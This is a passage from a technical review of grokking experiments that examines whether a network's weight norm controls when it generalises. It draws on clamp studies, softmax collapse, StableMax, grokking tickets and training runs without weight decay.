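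The first-passage study by Truong, Truong and colleagues found a fairly stable ratio of squared norms. Its coefficient of variation was 14%, which corresponds to about 7% for the ratio of norms. The estimates above vary far more, even across moduli that both studies used.

The training runs in the two studies evidently differed, because the squared norm shrank at different speeds. In the first-passage runs, it typically fell at about a quarter of 2ηλ, the rate that weight decay alone would produce. In the delay-law runs at p = 97, the average rate between memorisation and the estimated norm at grokking was about 60% of 2ηλ. The stable ratio may hold only for the first-passage set-up.

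### Other optimisers and architectures

The optimiser can change how a network distributes its weights at the grokking step. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each weight matrix's update about equally strong in every direction. Both optimisers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001. In the Muon runs, Muon trained only the hidden matrices, and AdamW trained the embeddings and the output layer.

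Wang measured the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch an input. At grokking, it averaged 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. Removing Muon's extra scaling factor gave 6.2, while keeping the scaling but removing the reshaping gave 11.0, so the reshaping accounts for most of the difference.

Wang describes the Muon networks as having reached a lower-norm solution, but a matrix with a smaller largest singular value can have a larger total norm. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, and Muon tends to make those values more equal. A matrix with 128 singular values of 5.5 has a norm of 62, while one with ten singular values of 15.9 and the rest zero has a norm of 50. The released logs include the total weight norm, so readers can check which optimiser led to the larger one.

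The study also shows that the grokking step can be ambiguous. AdamW networks first reached 95% test accuracy at about step 2,400, but then fell back and did not stay above that level until about step 4,500 on average. Muon networks stayed above 95% from the first crossing. If an AdamW network's norm changes between those two steps, its norm at grokking depends on which step is used.

The norm at grokking also varies with architecture. Truong, Doan and colleagues' attention model without LayerNorm grokked at a norm of about 37, compared with about 55 for their MLP at p = 59. Across studies, the difference between architectures depends heavily on whether total or RMS norms are compared. With p = 97, AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, Truong, Doan and colleagues' MLP grokked at a total norm of 67, Manir and Rupa's transformer at 46, and the transformer of Truong, Truong and colleagues at an estimated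 36. The corresponding RMS norms are 0.21, 0.025 and 0.08, an eightfold range.

### Settings that move the norm

| Setting | Change | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (MLP) | 30% to 65% of the table | within 3% at grokking |
| Learning rate (MLP, λ = 3) | tenfold | under 1% at grokking |
| Weight decay (MLP) | λ from 3 to 0.3 | up 29% at grokking |
| Weight decay (transformer) | λ from 1 to 0.1 | up 170% at end of run |
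| Modulus (MLP) | 29 to 97 | up 60% at grokking |
| Modulus (transformer) | 53 to 127 | up 51% at end of run |
| Operation (transformer) | addition to multiplication | up 13–18% at end of run |
| Architecture | MLP to attention model without LayerNorm | down about 33% at grokking |

Only changes to the amount of training data or the learning rate left the norm at grokking nearly unchanged, and both results come from one small MLP. The evidence supports a characteristic norm for a fixed network, task, optimiser and weight decay, but not one that stays the same when any of those change.

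The effects of width and activation function on the norm at grokking remain unsettled. Manir and Rupa's runs don't isolate width, and they compare ReLU with GELU using only one seed each. Kataria varied the width fourfold but did not report norms for each width. A direct test would change only the width or only the activation function, use several seeds per setting, and measure both the total and the RMS norm at grokking.

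## Experiments that hold or reset the norm

Recording the norm during training cannot show whether it causes grokking. Weight decay, the training data and the task all affect both the norm and the time at which a network generalises, so the two can change together even if neither causes the other. The norm could also change as a result of grokking, as in Varma and colleagues' theory, where it falls because a more efficient circuit has taken over. To test whether the norm is a cause, experimenters have to set it themselves and see whether the timing changes.

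### Fixed-norm training in 2022

Liu and colleagues held the weight norm constant in a 2022 experiment with a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They shrank the initial weights to 0.8 times their standard size, then rescaled them after every step to keep the total norm constant. Training and test accuracy rose together, with almost no grokking delay.

This run changed both the initial norm and the norm throughout training, so it cannot show which change removed the delay. Liu and colleagues also trained the transformer at other fixed norms, from 0.1 to 4 times the standard value, and found the U-shaped test loss that their theory predicts. But a plot of final losses can't show whether a network will never generalise or only needs more steps.

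### The clamp experiment

In June 2026, Truong, Doan and colleagues measured how long grokking takes at several fixed norms. They used the small MLP from their free runs, with weight decay λ = 1 and 40% of the addition table modulo 59 as training data. In free training, this network grokked at a total norm of about 54.6. Once the network had memorised its training data but had not yet generalised, they began multiplying all the weights by a common factor after every step to keep the total norm at a chosen value. The relative held norm, ρ, is that value divided by 54.6.

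They combined four values of ρ with four learning rates and trained 16 seeds for each combination, for up to 30,000 steps. For a given seed and learning rate, the runs at different values of ρ started from the same weights, used the same training cells and followed the same path until the clamp began, so any difference in timing between them must come from the clamp.

The table gives the median grokking step for each combination:

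| ρ | Total norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at all four norms, but much later at the higher ones. At η = 0.001, raising the norm by 53% made the median time to grok 19 times as long. The learning rate mattered far less, since an eightfold increase shortened the median by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

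### The exponential law

Truong, Doan and colleagues describe the grokking step T with an exponential law:

T = A e^(kρ)

Here A depends on the task and the learning rate, and k is about 7.5. The grokking time therefore doubles each time the held norm increases by about 9% of its usual value. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 should multiply the time by e^(7.5 × 0.3), or 9.5. The measured factor at η = 0.001 was 9.0.

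Three or four norms are too few to establish the shape of a curve, so they repeated the experiment at η = 0.001 with ten norms between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.30. The law fitted well up to ρ = 1.25, with k = 7.64 (95% confidence interval 7.47 to 7.81).

The law is less exact at higher learning rates. For ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, the medians in the table give an exponent k of 7.3 at η = 0.001 and 8.7 to 9.0 at the other three rates, although the paper reports about 7.4 and a close fit at all four. R² for a straight-line fit to log T also falls, from 0.998 at η = 0.001 to 0.945 at η = 0.008. One possible reason is that T includes the steps before the clamp began. Those steps don't depend on ρ, so they make up a larger share of T in faster runs and flatten the lower end of the curve.

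Truong, Doan and colleagues then tested whether the law holds for other task sizes. They measured the usual norm at grokking for each modulus p and clamped 12 networks at each of several multiples of that norm. The exponent fell as p grew, with values of 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07 for p = 41, 53, 59 and 71. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and a single exponent of 7.49 fits all four moduli with an R² of 0.996. A similar clamp on an attention model without LayerNorm also gave an exponential law, with an exponent about twice as large.

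The paper argues that timing depends on the norm relative to its usual value for the task, but the evidence for this is weak. Using the absolute norm instead lowers R² only to 0.988, and each modulus has its own constant in both fits. The usual norm also differs by only about 27% between p = 41 and p = 71, so the relative and absolute versions make similar predictions.

### High norms and short budgets

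At high norms, grokking comes sooner than the law predicts, by an amount that depends on the modulus. At ρ = 1.30, the grokking time for p = 59 was about 0.7 times the predicted value. For p = 41, it was 39,000 steps instead of the predicted 100,000, a ratio of 0.39.

These slow runs also show that a short experiment can make a delay look like a failure to generalise. At η = 0.001, no network held at ρ = 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps, and Truong, Doan and colleagues had concluded from earlier, shorter runs that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks grokked at each learning rate. When they allowed 160,000 steps for p = 41 and p = 59, all 12 networks at each modulus grokked before step 47,000.

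In the one failure, at a low total norm of 34 (p = 31 and ρ = 0.85), the networks memorised their training data but did not grok within the time allowed. Truong, Doan and colleagues suggest that the rule for addition needs some minimum norm to form efficiently, and they left this modulus out of their fit. Since the networks could still memorise the data, the problem was not simply a lack of capacity. But test accuracy was still rising slowly, so this may be another long delay, and a longer run could show whether the networks eventually grok.

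### The clamp at ρ = 1 and one-shot rescaling

Multiplying the weights at every step might itself disrupt training. The runs at ρ = 1.00 test this because they rescale the weights in the same way but hold the norm at its usual value at grokking. They grokked at about the same time as free networks, so rescaling alone does not cause the delay.

In free training, the network's norm approaches 54.6 from above. If high norms slow grokking and the free network spent most of the delay at much higher norms, then holding the norm at 54.6 from the start of the clamp should have made the network grok sooner. It did not, so the free network's norm was probably near 54.6 for most of the delay. This supports the view that norms at grokking cluster because the norm has nearly levelled off by then.

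Truong, Doan and colleagues also rescaled the norm once and then let training continue freely. Rescaling it to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value left the median grokking time within about 15% of that in free training. By contrast, holding the norm throughout training changed the median by a factor of 7.3 between ρ = 0.90 and ρ = 1.15. A single 20% reduction of only the embedding, hidden or output weights changed the grokking time by at most about 3%.

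After a single change to the norm, the optimiser brings it back towards its usual path. The same thing happened when the MLP started from small weights and trained freely. Its norm rose again, and it grokked at about the usual time. If Liu and colleagues' transformer behaves the same way, its grokking delay disappeared because they held the norm low throughout training, not because it started with small weights.

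Rupa also made a one-time change, in an experiment on neural collapse, by multiplying the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 and then resuming training. This changed the average length of the layer's outputs from about 16 to 5 or 49. In all nine runs, including three unmodified ones, the length fell to about 1.1 by the time of collapse. Collapse took a mean of 287 epochs (passes through the training data) without rescaling and 317 after either change, a difference that was not statistically significant.

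Rescaling the weights once had little effect on grokking, while holding their norm fixed had a large effect. Rupa's experiment therefore doesn't rule out that holding the norm at an unusual value would change when grokking happens.

### The clamp as a change in weight decay

A low clamp might speed up grokking only because it acts like stronger regularisation. To check, Truong, Doan and colleagues trained free networks with weight decay λ between 1 and 8. Stronger decay gave lower norms and earlier grokking, and the clamps below ρ = 1 fell on the same curve. They accept that they cannot distinguish the speed-up at low norms from an effect of regularisation.

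They argue that the delay at high norms is different, because no weight decay setting would bring a free network to norms of 63 to 71. But their free networks with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at ρ = 1.15. The comparison stopped at λ = 1, so it left out the weaker weight decay that matters for high norms.

The update rule shows why weak weight decay and a high clamp should have similar effects. Let u be AdamW's rescaled gradient, m / (√v + ε), and let s be the factor that restores the norm after a step. A clamped step is then

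θ ← s [(1 − ηλ) θ − ηu]

Since s is very close to 1, this is almost the same as an ordinary AdamW step with a different weight decay λ′:

θ ← (1 − ηλ′) θ − ηu, with λ′ ≈ λ + (1 − s)/η

If the norm would otherwise fall, s is greater than 1, so λ′ is smaller than λ. Holding the norm high is therefore like using weaker weight decay, and holding it low is like using stronger weight decay. This argument follows from the form of the update and is not in the paper.

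The relation between weight decay and the norm may also explain the exponential law. In a simple model where the norm settles at an equilibrium, the norm changes only with the logarithm of weight decay, so the weight decay needed to maintain a given norm falls roughly exponentially as the norm rises. If grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay, as Liu and colleagues found, it should rise roughly exponentially with the held norm.

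The published numbers fit this fairly well, though less closely at lower norms. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 should make grokking take 3.3 times as long, and the clamp at the corresponding norm, ρ = 1.15, also took 3.3 times as long as the clamp at ρ = 1.00. Raising λ from 1 to 3 lowers the free norm at grokking to 49 and should cut the time to about 33%, while the exponential law gives about 45% for a clamp at that norm.

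The effect of the learning rate is harder to explain. If the timing depended only on ηλ′, raising η eightfold should cut the grokking time about eightfold, but the time fell by a factor of 3.2 at most, so this account is incomplete at best. Recording s at each step would give λ′ directly and show whether it predicts the grokking time.

The clamp experiment shows that forcing the norm to a different value changes when a network groks. It does not show whether the timing depends on the size of the weights itself or only on how strongly training has to shrink them to keep them at that size.

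### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

The clamp experiment rules out version (d), a gate at the usual norm, for this network, because the networks generalised while their norm stayed 30% above that value. Truong, Doan and colleagues leave open whether grokking becomes impossible at much higher norms. They present the exponential law as a complement to the logarithmic delay law for free training. But in their group's first-passage theory, a network must reach a threshold norm to grok, and the clamped networks grokked without reaching the usual norm.

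Version (c), in which the norm must fall to a fixed fraction of its value at memorisation, fails too. Matched runs at the same learning rate had the same norm at memorisation but grokked at norms from 46 to 71, so the fraction differed by up to 53% between runs.

Version (b), one norm for each family of networks, still describes training in which nobody holds or resets the norm. Networks of this kind with the same task and weight decay then grok at nearly the same norm, but they do not need to reach that norm to generalise.

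### Sparse parity

The regularity is weaker on sparse parity, the task of telling whether a few particular bits have an odd sum. When Truong, Doan and colleagues trained an MLP on this task, a fourfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time about fourfold but the norm at grokking by only about 3%. The norm depended on weight decay, as it did in modular addition. But it also varied with the amount of training data, which had almost no effect on it in modular addition. So even within one task and architecture, runs may need the same training set size, as well as the same weight decay, to grok at a common norm.

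Parity networks clamped at a given norm, whether above or below the usual value, grokked at about the same time as free networks whose weight decay led to that norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues treat this as a difference from modular addition, and suggest that parity has many solutions spread over a range of norms, while modular addition has nearly one. A simpler possibility is that the two tasks behave alike, and that modular addition networks clamped at high norms would also match free networks if the comparison included free networks with weaker weight decay.

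Three months earlier, Truong, Truong and colleagues had found no grokking delay on three-bit parities in the 15 parity runs of their delay-law study. With strings of 40 bits, the networks passed 95% test accuracy an average of about 120 steps before they memorised the training data.

The amount of training data most likely explains the disagreement. Truong, Truong and colleagues attribute the missing delay to abundant data, which let the MLP find the rule without first memorising the examples. There are only 1,140 ways to choose three bits out of 20, so in principle a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right ones. With less training data, the network can memorise the examples faster than it finds the rule, and so generalise late.

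Different definitions of grokking may also contribute. The clamp study records a grokking step whether or not generalisation was delayed, so a network that generalises at once still has a "norm at grokking". The delay-law study counts a run as grokking only if generalisation comes after memorisation.

### Grokking tickets

Other experiments test whether two networks with the same norm can generalise at different times. In a 2023 study, Minegishi and colleagues retrained subnetworks that they call "grokked tickets". Each ticket kept the 40% of weights with the largest magnitudes in the grokked network. Tickets shortened the delay before generalisation on the main task, addition modulo 67 with an MLP, and also in a transformer and on sparse parity.

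The tickets generalised much sooner than full networks with the same initial norm. Sparsity does not explain the difference, because equally sparse networks produced by other pruning methods generalised no faster than usual. Tickets taken before epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet generalised, never generalised fully, while those taken later did so with little delay. Early and late tickets kept the same share of weights and took their starting values from the same initial network, so they differed mainly in which connections remained.

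However, the experiment matched norms only at the start of training, and in the clamp study the effects of changing the starting norm wore off. The tickets also have an advantage because their connections were chosen using a network that had already solved the task. A closer test would clamp a ticket and a full network at the same norm throughout training.

Minegishi and colleagues also turned a memorising network into a generalising one by choosing which weights to keep, without changing their values. This shows that a network that has only memorised its training data can already contain a subnetwork that generalises. But setting the other weights to zero lowers the norm, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the norm.

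### Matching the norm throughout training

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of whether the norm is enough for grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and measured the spectral entropy of its last hidden layer, which is how evenly the layer's outputs vary across directions. Spectral entropy is 1 if the outputs vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. In ten runs, it fell before the network generalised, and it was about 0.61 at the grokking step.

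To slow this fall, they mixed the layer's output for each training example with 10% of the output for another example before computing the loss. The mean grokking step rose from 14,360 to 19,420. They then repeated the experiment with 30 seeds while rescaling the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in ordinary training. The delay remained, with 28 networks grokking at step 22,664 on average and two not grokking within 50,000 steps. This suggests that mixing did not delay grokking only by changing the norm.

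Networks with the same norm path grokked more than 8,000 steps apart on average, so the norm alone did not set the timing. It is less clear that spectral entropy set it, because mixing also makes the training task harder and changes the gradients and AdamW's running averages. Truong, Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these side effects could contribute to the delay. They also did not test rescaling without mixing, which would have shown whether following the prescribed norm path slows grokking by itself.

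The ordinary runs support the same conclusion. Some saved states had nearly the same norm but very different entropy and test accuracy. In a power-law fit across 1,436 measurements taken before grokking, the norm accounted for about 7% of the variation in the time left until grokking, while the entropy's distance from its threshold accounted for about 51%.

Low entropy was not enough for generalisation either. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The paper attributes this to the architecture and suggests that attention helps a network form the periodic codes that solve modular addition. Some other difference in the network or its training must also have mattered, because the same group's later clamp study used an MLP on the same modulus and every clamped network grokked.

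## Grokking with a rising norm or without weight decay

Truong, Doan and colleagues held the norm high by force, and their networks still grokked. Training without weight decay tests the threshold hypothesis without a clamp. Nothing then shrinks every weight at every step, and the norm usually rises. Part of the rise is simple geometry. If training moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, the squared norm becomes

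‖θ₀ + Δ‖² = ‖θ₀‖² + 2 θ₀·Δ + ‖Δ‖²

With thousands of random initial weights, a displacement unrelated to θ₀ is almost perpendicular to it, so the middle term is small and the norm grows.

A network that groks with a rising norm refutes version (c), the fixed ratio, if its norm is higher at grokking than at memorisation. A rising norm alone does not refute (a) or (b), which concern the norm's value, so testing them requires comparing values between networks. Version (d) is harder to refute, because its defenders could place the gate above every norm the network reached. But the network would then have been below the gate for the whole delay, so the gate could not explain why generalisation came late.

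### Softmax collapse

Networks trained on modular addition without weight decay often never generalise. Prieto and colleagues traced many of these failures to rounding errors, so the failures don't necessarily show that the norm has to fall.

A network turns its scores z₁, …, z_p into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each e^(z_k) by the sum of all the exponentials. Computers do this with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct score exceeds every other score by about 16, adding the other exponentials no longer changes the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

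Naïve loss minimisation, in which the gradient mainly scales the weights up along their current direction, pushes networks towards this point. After networks had fitted their training data, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9 in the output layers (1 means the same direction).

Prieto and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units on addition modulo 113, using AdamW without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before any improvement in test accuracy. With more data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. The rise lasted longer when the softmax used 64-bit numbers. In another run, they cut off the gradient for the correct scores at epoch 6,000, while the network was generalising, and the network stopped improving in much the same way.

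Higher precision only postpones the problem. In 64-bit arithmetic, the correct score has to lead by about 36 instead of 16 before the problem occurs. The scores of a bias-free network with three weight matrices grow with the cube of its norm, so a 31% increase in the norm raises the lead from 16 to 36.

A run that fails to grok without weight decay is therefore weak evidence that grokking requires the norm to fall, because the network may have stopped receiving a usable gradient.

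### StableMax and the projected gradient

To avoid the collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

They call the result StableMax. If the correct score is 100 and the other 112 scores are −100, the softmax loss is zero to machine precision, but the StableMax loss is about 0.011. Making all the scores ten times larger reduces the StableMax loss only to about 0.0001, so the gradient is still nonzero.

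With this change, MLPs grokked without any regularisation on modular addition, sparse parity and 200 handwritten digits from MNIST, and their norm rose substantially during grokking. These runs refute version (c) for those networks and show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. They also conflict with the conclusion of the necessity theorem, although the theorem assumes some weight decay.

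StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so the networks may have generalised for another reason. The 64-bit runs are partial evidence against this, because they used the ordinary loss and still made more progress.

The networks also seem to have learned a solution similar to that of networks trained with weight decay. On modular addition, the output layer of an MLP that grokked with StableMax relied on a small number of frequencies, as those networks do. Prieto and colleagues describe this evidence as superficial. If it holds up, networks can reach similar solutions whether their norm rises or falls.

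Their other intervention removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ

A transformer trained this way with SGD on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting. An MLP trained on modular addition generalised sooner with the AdamW version of the method than with the best weight decay setting tested.

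The projected gradient may work because it stops naïve loss minimisation, because it keeps the norm low, or both. Since ∇⊥L is perpendicular to θ, a step of SGD raises the squared norm by only η²‖∇⊥L‖², so with small steps the method nearly holds the norm at its initial value. Liu and colleagues also removed the delay by holding a transformer at a low norm, and Truong, Doan and colleagues found that grokking comes earlier when the norm is held lower. Projecting the gradient while holding the norm at several different values would separate the two effects.

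Prieto and colleagues also offer a reason for the delay under ordinary weight decay. At first, scaling up the weights lowers the training loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty. The other parts of the gradient determine how the weights change only once these two effects balance. On this account, networks start to generalise only after their norm has approached an equilibrium.

### Slingshots and squared error

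In 2022, Thilak and colleagues reported another way for networks to generalise without weight decay, which they called the slingshot effect. With Adam and similar optimisers, training loss can spike as the final layer's norm levels off after rapid growth, and test accuracy can improve afterwards.

Prieto and colleagues suggest that softmax collapse could cause the spikes. Adam's steps, like AdamW's, are proportional to m/√v. If collapse sets many gradients to zero, v decays. When a gradient becomes nonzero again, m recovers much faster than v, because by default m averages over about 10 steps and v over about 1,000. If both had decayed to zero, ten steps of a constant gradient would make the update about 6.5 times its normal size. This could move the network out of the collapsed state.

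This explanation is still tentative. It fits earlier findings, cited by Prieto and colleagues, that slingshots can disappear in 64-bit arithmetic and that raising ε, the constant Adam adds to √v, stops both slingshots and grokking. But networks can also grok without slingshots. The effect bears on the threshold hypothesis mainly by showing that grokking does not require weight decay. It does not refute a version of the hypothesis based on the total norm, because one layer's norm can grow while the total falls.

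Softmax collapse cannot occur with squared error, which compares the scores directly with target values. Larger scores eventually overshoot their targets, so scaling up the weights stops reducing the loss. This helps to explain why Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. They attribute the grokking to a late change from lazy training to learning new features. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes one of their examples, a network trained on modular addition whose norm rose during the transition to generalisation, so a norm falling to a threshold cannot have been the trigger in that run.

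The transition from lazy training may not be enough to cause grokking in other networks. In shallow networks with squared error, Prieto and colleagues could also control the delay by changing Kumar and colleagues' output multiplier. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy, changing the multiplier altered when the network fitted its training data, but no value produced grokking without regularisation.

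### Sparse and low-rank solutions

Other penalties besides weight decay can also change a network's weights after it has fitted its data. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tried two in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalising it favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it favours matrices of low rank, which combine only a few independent patterns.

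Either penalty can fall while the total norm rises. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, but an L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from each weight's magnitude, so small weights reach zero first. For example, four weights of 1 have an L1 norm of 4 and a total (L2) norm of 2. If training replaces them with a single weight of 3, the L1 norm falls to 3 and the total norm rises to 3.

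Notsawo and colleagues trained an MLP with one hidden ReLU layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. L1, nuclear-norm and ordinary L2 penalties all led to grokking, and weaker penalties delayed generalisation longer. In a run with the L1 penalty, the total norm rose and fell after memorisation and grew as the network generalised. This counts against version (c) and shows that the total norm is a poor guide to progress when the penalty acts on a different quantity.

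They also prove a general result about the delay. Under assumptions about the loss near the starting point, training first fits the data and then needs about

Δt = d² / (ηβδ)

further steps to bring the penalty close to its minimum. Here β is the strength of the penalty, δ is the desired precision, and d is the distance from the weights at memorisation to the nearest solution that minimises the loss and penalty together. With weight decay as the penalty, this gives the same inverse dependence on ηλ as Liu and colleagues' formula, but without a critical norm.

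Their matrix completion experiment shows why the norm rises. The model had to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 of its 100 entries. The fit with the smallest total norm puts zeros in the 30 missing cells. The correct matrix has the same 70 known entries and mostly nonzero values elsewhere, so its norm is larger, by about 20% if the missing entries are of typical size. With a nuclear-norm penalty, training first approached the zero-filled fit and later recovered the correct matrix. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.0001, the timescale 1/(ηβ) is 100,000 steps.

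In this problem, the norm at generalisation is the norm of the target matrix. Multiplying every entry of the target by ten would also multiply the final norm by ten, so no single norm could hold for all such models, although one could restrict version (a) to classification.

Weight decay failed on a similar problem. Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model to find 100 unknown values, only five of them nonzero, from fewer than 100 measurements. When the model started from a large norm, weight decay produced a sudden drop in the test error as the norm shrank, but the model never found the correct values. They call this "grokking without understanding". A falling norm can therefore produce an abrupt transition without generalisation.

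Depth can replace the explicit penalty. If each unknown value a is a product of two trainable numbers u and v, gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to u² + v². Values near zero therefore change much more slowly than values that have already grown, which favours sparse solutions. Notsawo and colleagues recovered the sparse values this way from small initial weights, without any regularisation. The weights had to grow from near zero to represent the answer, so their norm cannot have fallen to a threshold.

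Depth also changes what weight decay does. For a given product a = uv, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2|a|, so weight decay on u and v acts like an L1 penalty on a. With large initial weights and weak weight decay, the deeper models did grok. Whether a small weight norm favours the correct solution depends on how the network represents that solution.

### Networks that learned from a grokked teacher

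*When Data Falls Short* reports that grokking occurs with zero weight decay and a continuously rising norm, but the networks behind this claim learned partly from another network that had already grokked. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi first trained a one-layer transformer, the teacher, on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second network, the student, on the same operation modulo 107, using both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation. Both stages used StableMax.

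The students generalised both with AdamW at λ = 1 and with Adam without weight decay. In the Adam runs, the norm rose throughout training. When trained on only 20% of the table, networks without a teacher failed to grok within 30,000 steps under either optimiser, while the students generalised quickly.

The comparison at 30% of the table is less favourable to the claim. Without a teacher, the network trained with AdamW grokked, but the one trained with Adam did not within 15,000 steps. That network used StableMax, so softmax collapse is unlikely to explain the failure. Prieto and colleagues' MLPs did grok with StableMax and no weight decay, but they were trained on 40% of a slightly larger table. The transformer may have needed more data, more steps or some weight decay.

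These students show that a network can learn modular arithmetic while its norm rises, so generalisation does not require a fall in the norm. They are weaker evidence about grokking, because the teacher supplied information that ordinary training lacks and shortened the delay, which disappeared in some of the paper's later distillation runs. Prieto and colleagues' networks, trained without a teacher, are a better test of version (c), which is about delayed generalisation.

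### Image and text data, and generalisation that later collapses

In 2024, Golechha extended the argument beyond arithmetic with experiments on MNIST and on IMDb, a collection of film reviews. According to Truong, Doan and colleagues, Golechha's networks grokked outside the expected range of norms, and some grokked without weight decay while their norm increased. Golechha concluded that weight norms are correlated with grokking but do not cause it. If the expected range means one common value or band, these results count against version (a). *Two Speeds of Learning* notes that the MNIST runs used a modified loss.

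Golechha proposed three other measures of progress:

- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs below a chosen threshold.
- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ |w| log |w|, summed over the weights. Golechha suggested that a sharp fall signals generalisation.
- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a tenth of its weights are set to zero. Golechha linked low values to solutions that generalise.

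Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, tested these measures in a much longer run. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units on 1,000 MNIST images, using squared error and AdamW without weight decay. They multiplied the initial parameters by 8, which helps delay generalisation. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then rose to a peak at about a million steps, but by ten million it had dropped to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this late drop in test accuracy anti-grokking.

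The norm rose continuously in this run, as *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports. The run therefore counts against version (c). A run with λ = 0.01 and the same architecture, data and initial scale is also evidence against a common value, because its norm fell or settled at a lower level. Weight decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about 2.7 every 200,000 steps, so the two norms should have been far apart by the time test accuracy peaked. Both networks generalised, so architecture, activation function and optimiser do not fix the norm at which a network generalises, contrary to Manir and Rupa's version of the hypothesis.

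The norm may not rise steadily in every run. When Prakash and Martin scaled the initial parameters by 4 instead, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during the period of high test accuracy and 27.6 after it. The first average covers a period when training accuracy was only about 73%, so the small dip can't be used to calculate the ratio of the norm at grokking to the norm at memorisation.

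The late collapse must come mainly from changes in the relative sizes of the weights, because growing all the weights by the same factor would not change the answers of a bias-free ReLU network. The collapse therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on the norm, even though test accuracy declined only slightly with weight decay.

Prakash and Martin link the collapse to a few extreme weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern but keeps the same values. Random matrix theory predicts how strongly a shuffled matrix can stretch an input. In the collapsed network, the stretching far exceeded that limit in some directions, which they call correlation traps. This can happen when a matrix contains a few huge entries, and one weight in the first layer had reached about −14.8. The evidence that traps cause the collapse is mixed, because they also appeared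 late in the run with weight decay, where accuracy held up much better.

Neither the norm nor Golechha's measures clearly distinguished the collapse from successful grokking. Weight entropy also fell sharply during the collapse, perhaps only because some weights became large. Each weight contributes −|w| log |w| to the entropy, which is negative when |w| exceeds 1, and a single weight of −14.8 contributes about −40.

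Prakash and Martin saw a similar collapse in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. The strongest periodic component of its scores was about seven times as large in the collapsed network as in the grokked one. They do not state the weight decay for this run, so the run cannot be a counterexample here.

### Limiting the hypothesis to networks with weight decay

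Defenders of a characteristic norm can reply that their claim doesn't cover these cases. Truong, Doan and colleagues claim only that the norm is stable when the architecture, optimiser, task size and weight decay are fixed. They add that the norm's control over the timing of grokking weakens under normalisation, under penalties on something other than the L2 norm, and on tasks whose solutions do not share a single norm.

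| Case | Penalty on the weights | Norm as the network generalises | Exception that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto and colleagues: MLP on modular addition, with StableMax | none | rises | none |
| Notsawo and colleagues: MLP on modular addition | L1 | rises | penalty other than L2 |
| Singh and colleagues: transformer with a teacher | none | rises | none that clearly applies |
| Prakash and Martin: MLP on MNIST | none | rises | possibly the task |

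The StableMax result on modular addition is the hardest to explain using this list. The network is an MLP without normalisation, no other penalty acts on it, and the task is the one on which the norm at grokking was most stable. The result still does not contradict the narrow claim about networks with the same weight decay, because this network has none. It also does not show that the norm has no effect on timing. The norm rose, but the network might have grokked sooner at a lower norm. Clamping the norm while training with StableMax and no weight decay would test this.

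Simple models give some support to limiting the claim. *The Geometry of Grokking* studies linear models that learn to add from a single example. In these models, only weight decay leads from an arbitrary fit to the correct one. Without it, the gradient changes all the weights equally, so any initial differences between them remain. The norm has to fall because the correct fit happens to be the one with the smallest norm, which is not true in matrix completion. In the statistical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, a delay can occur without regularisation, but regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given level of test performance.

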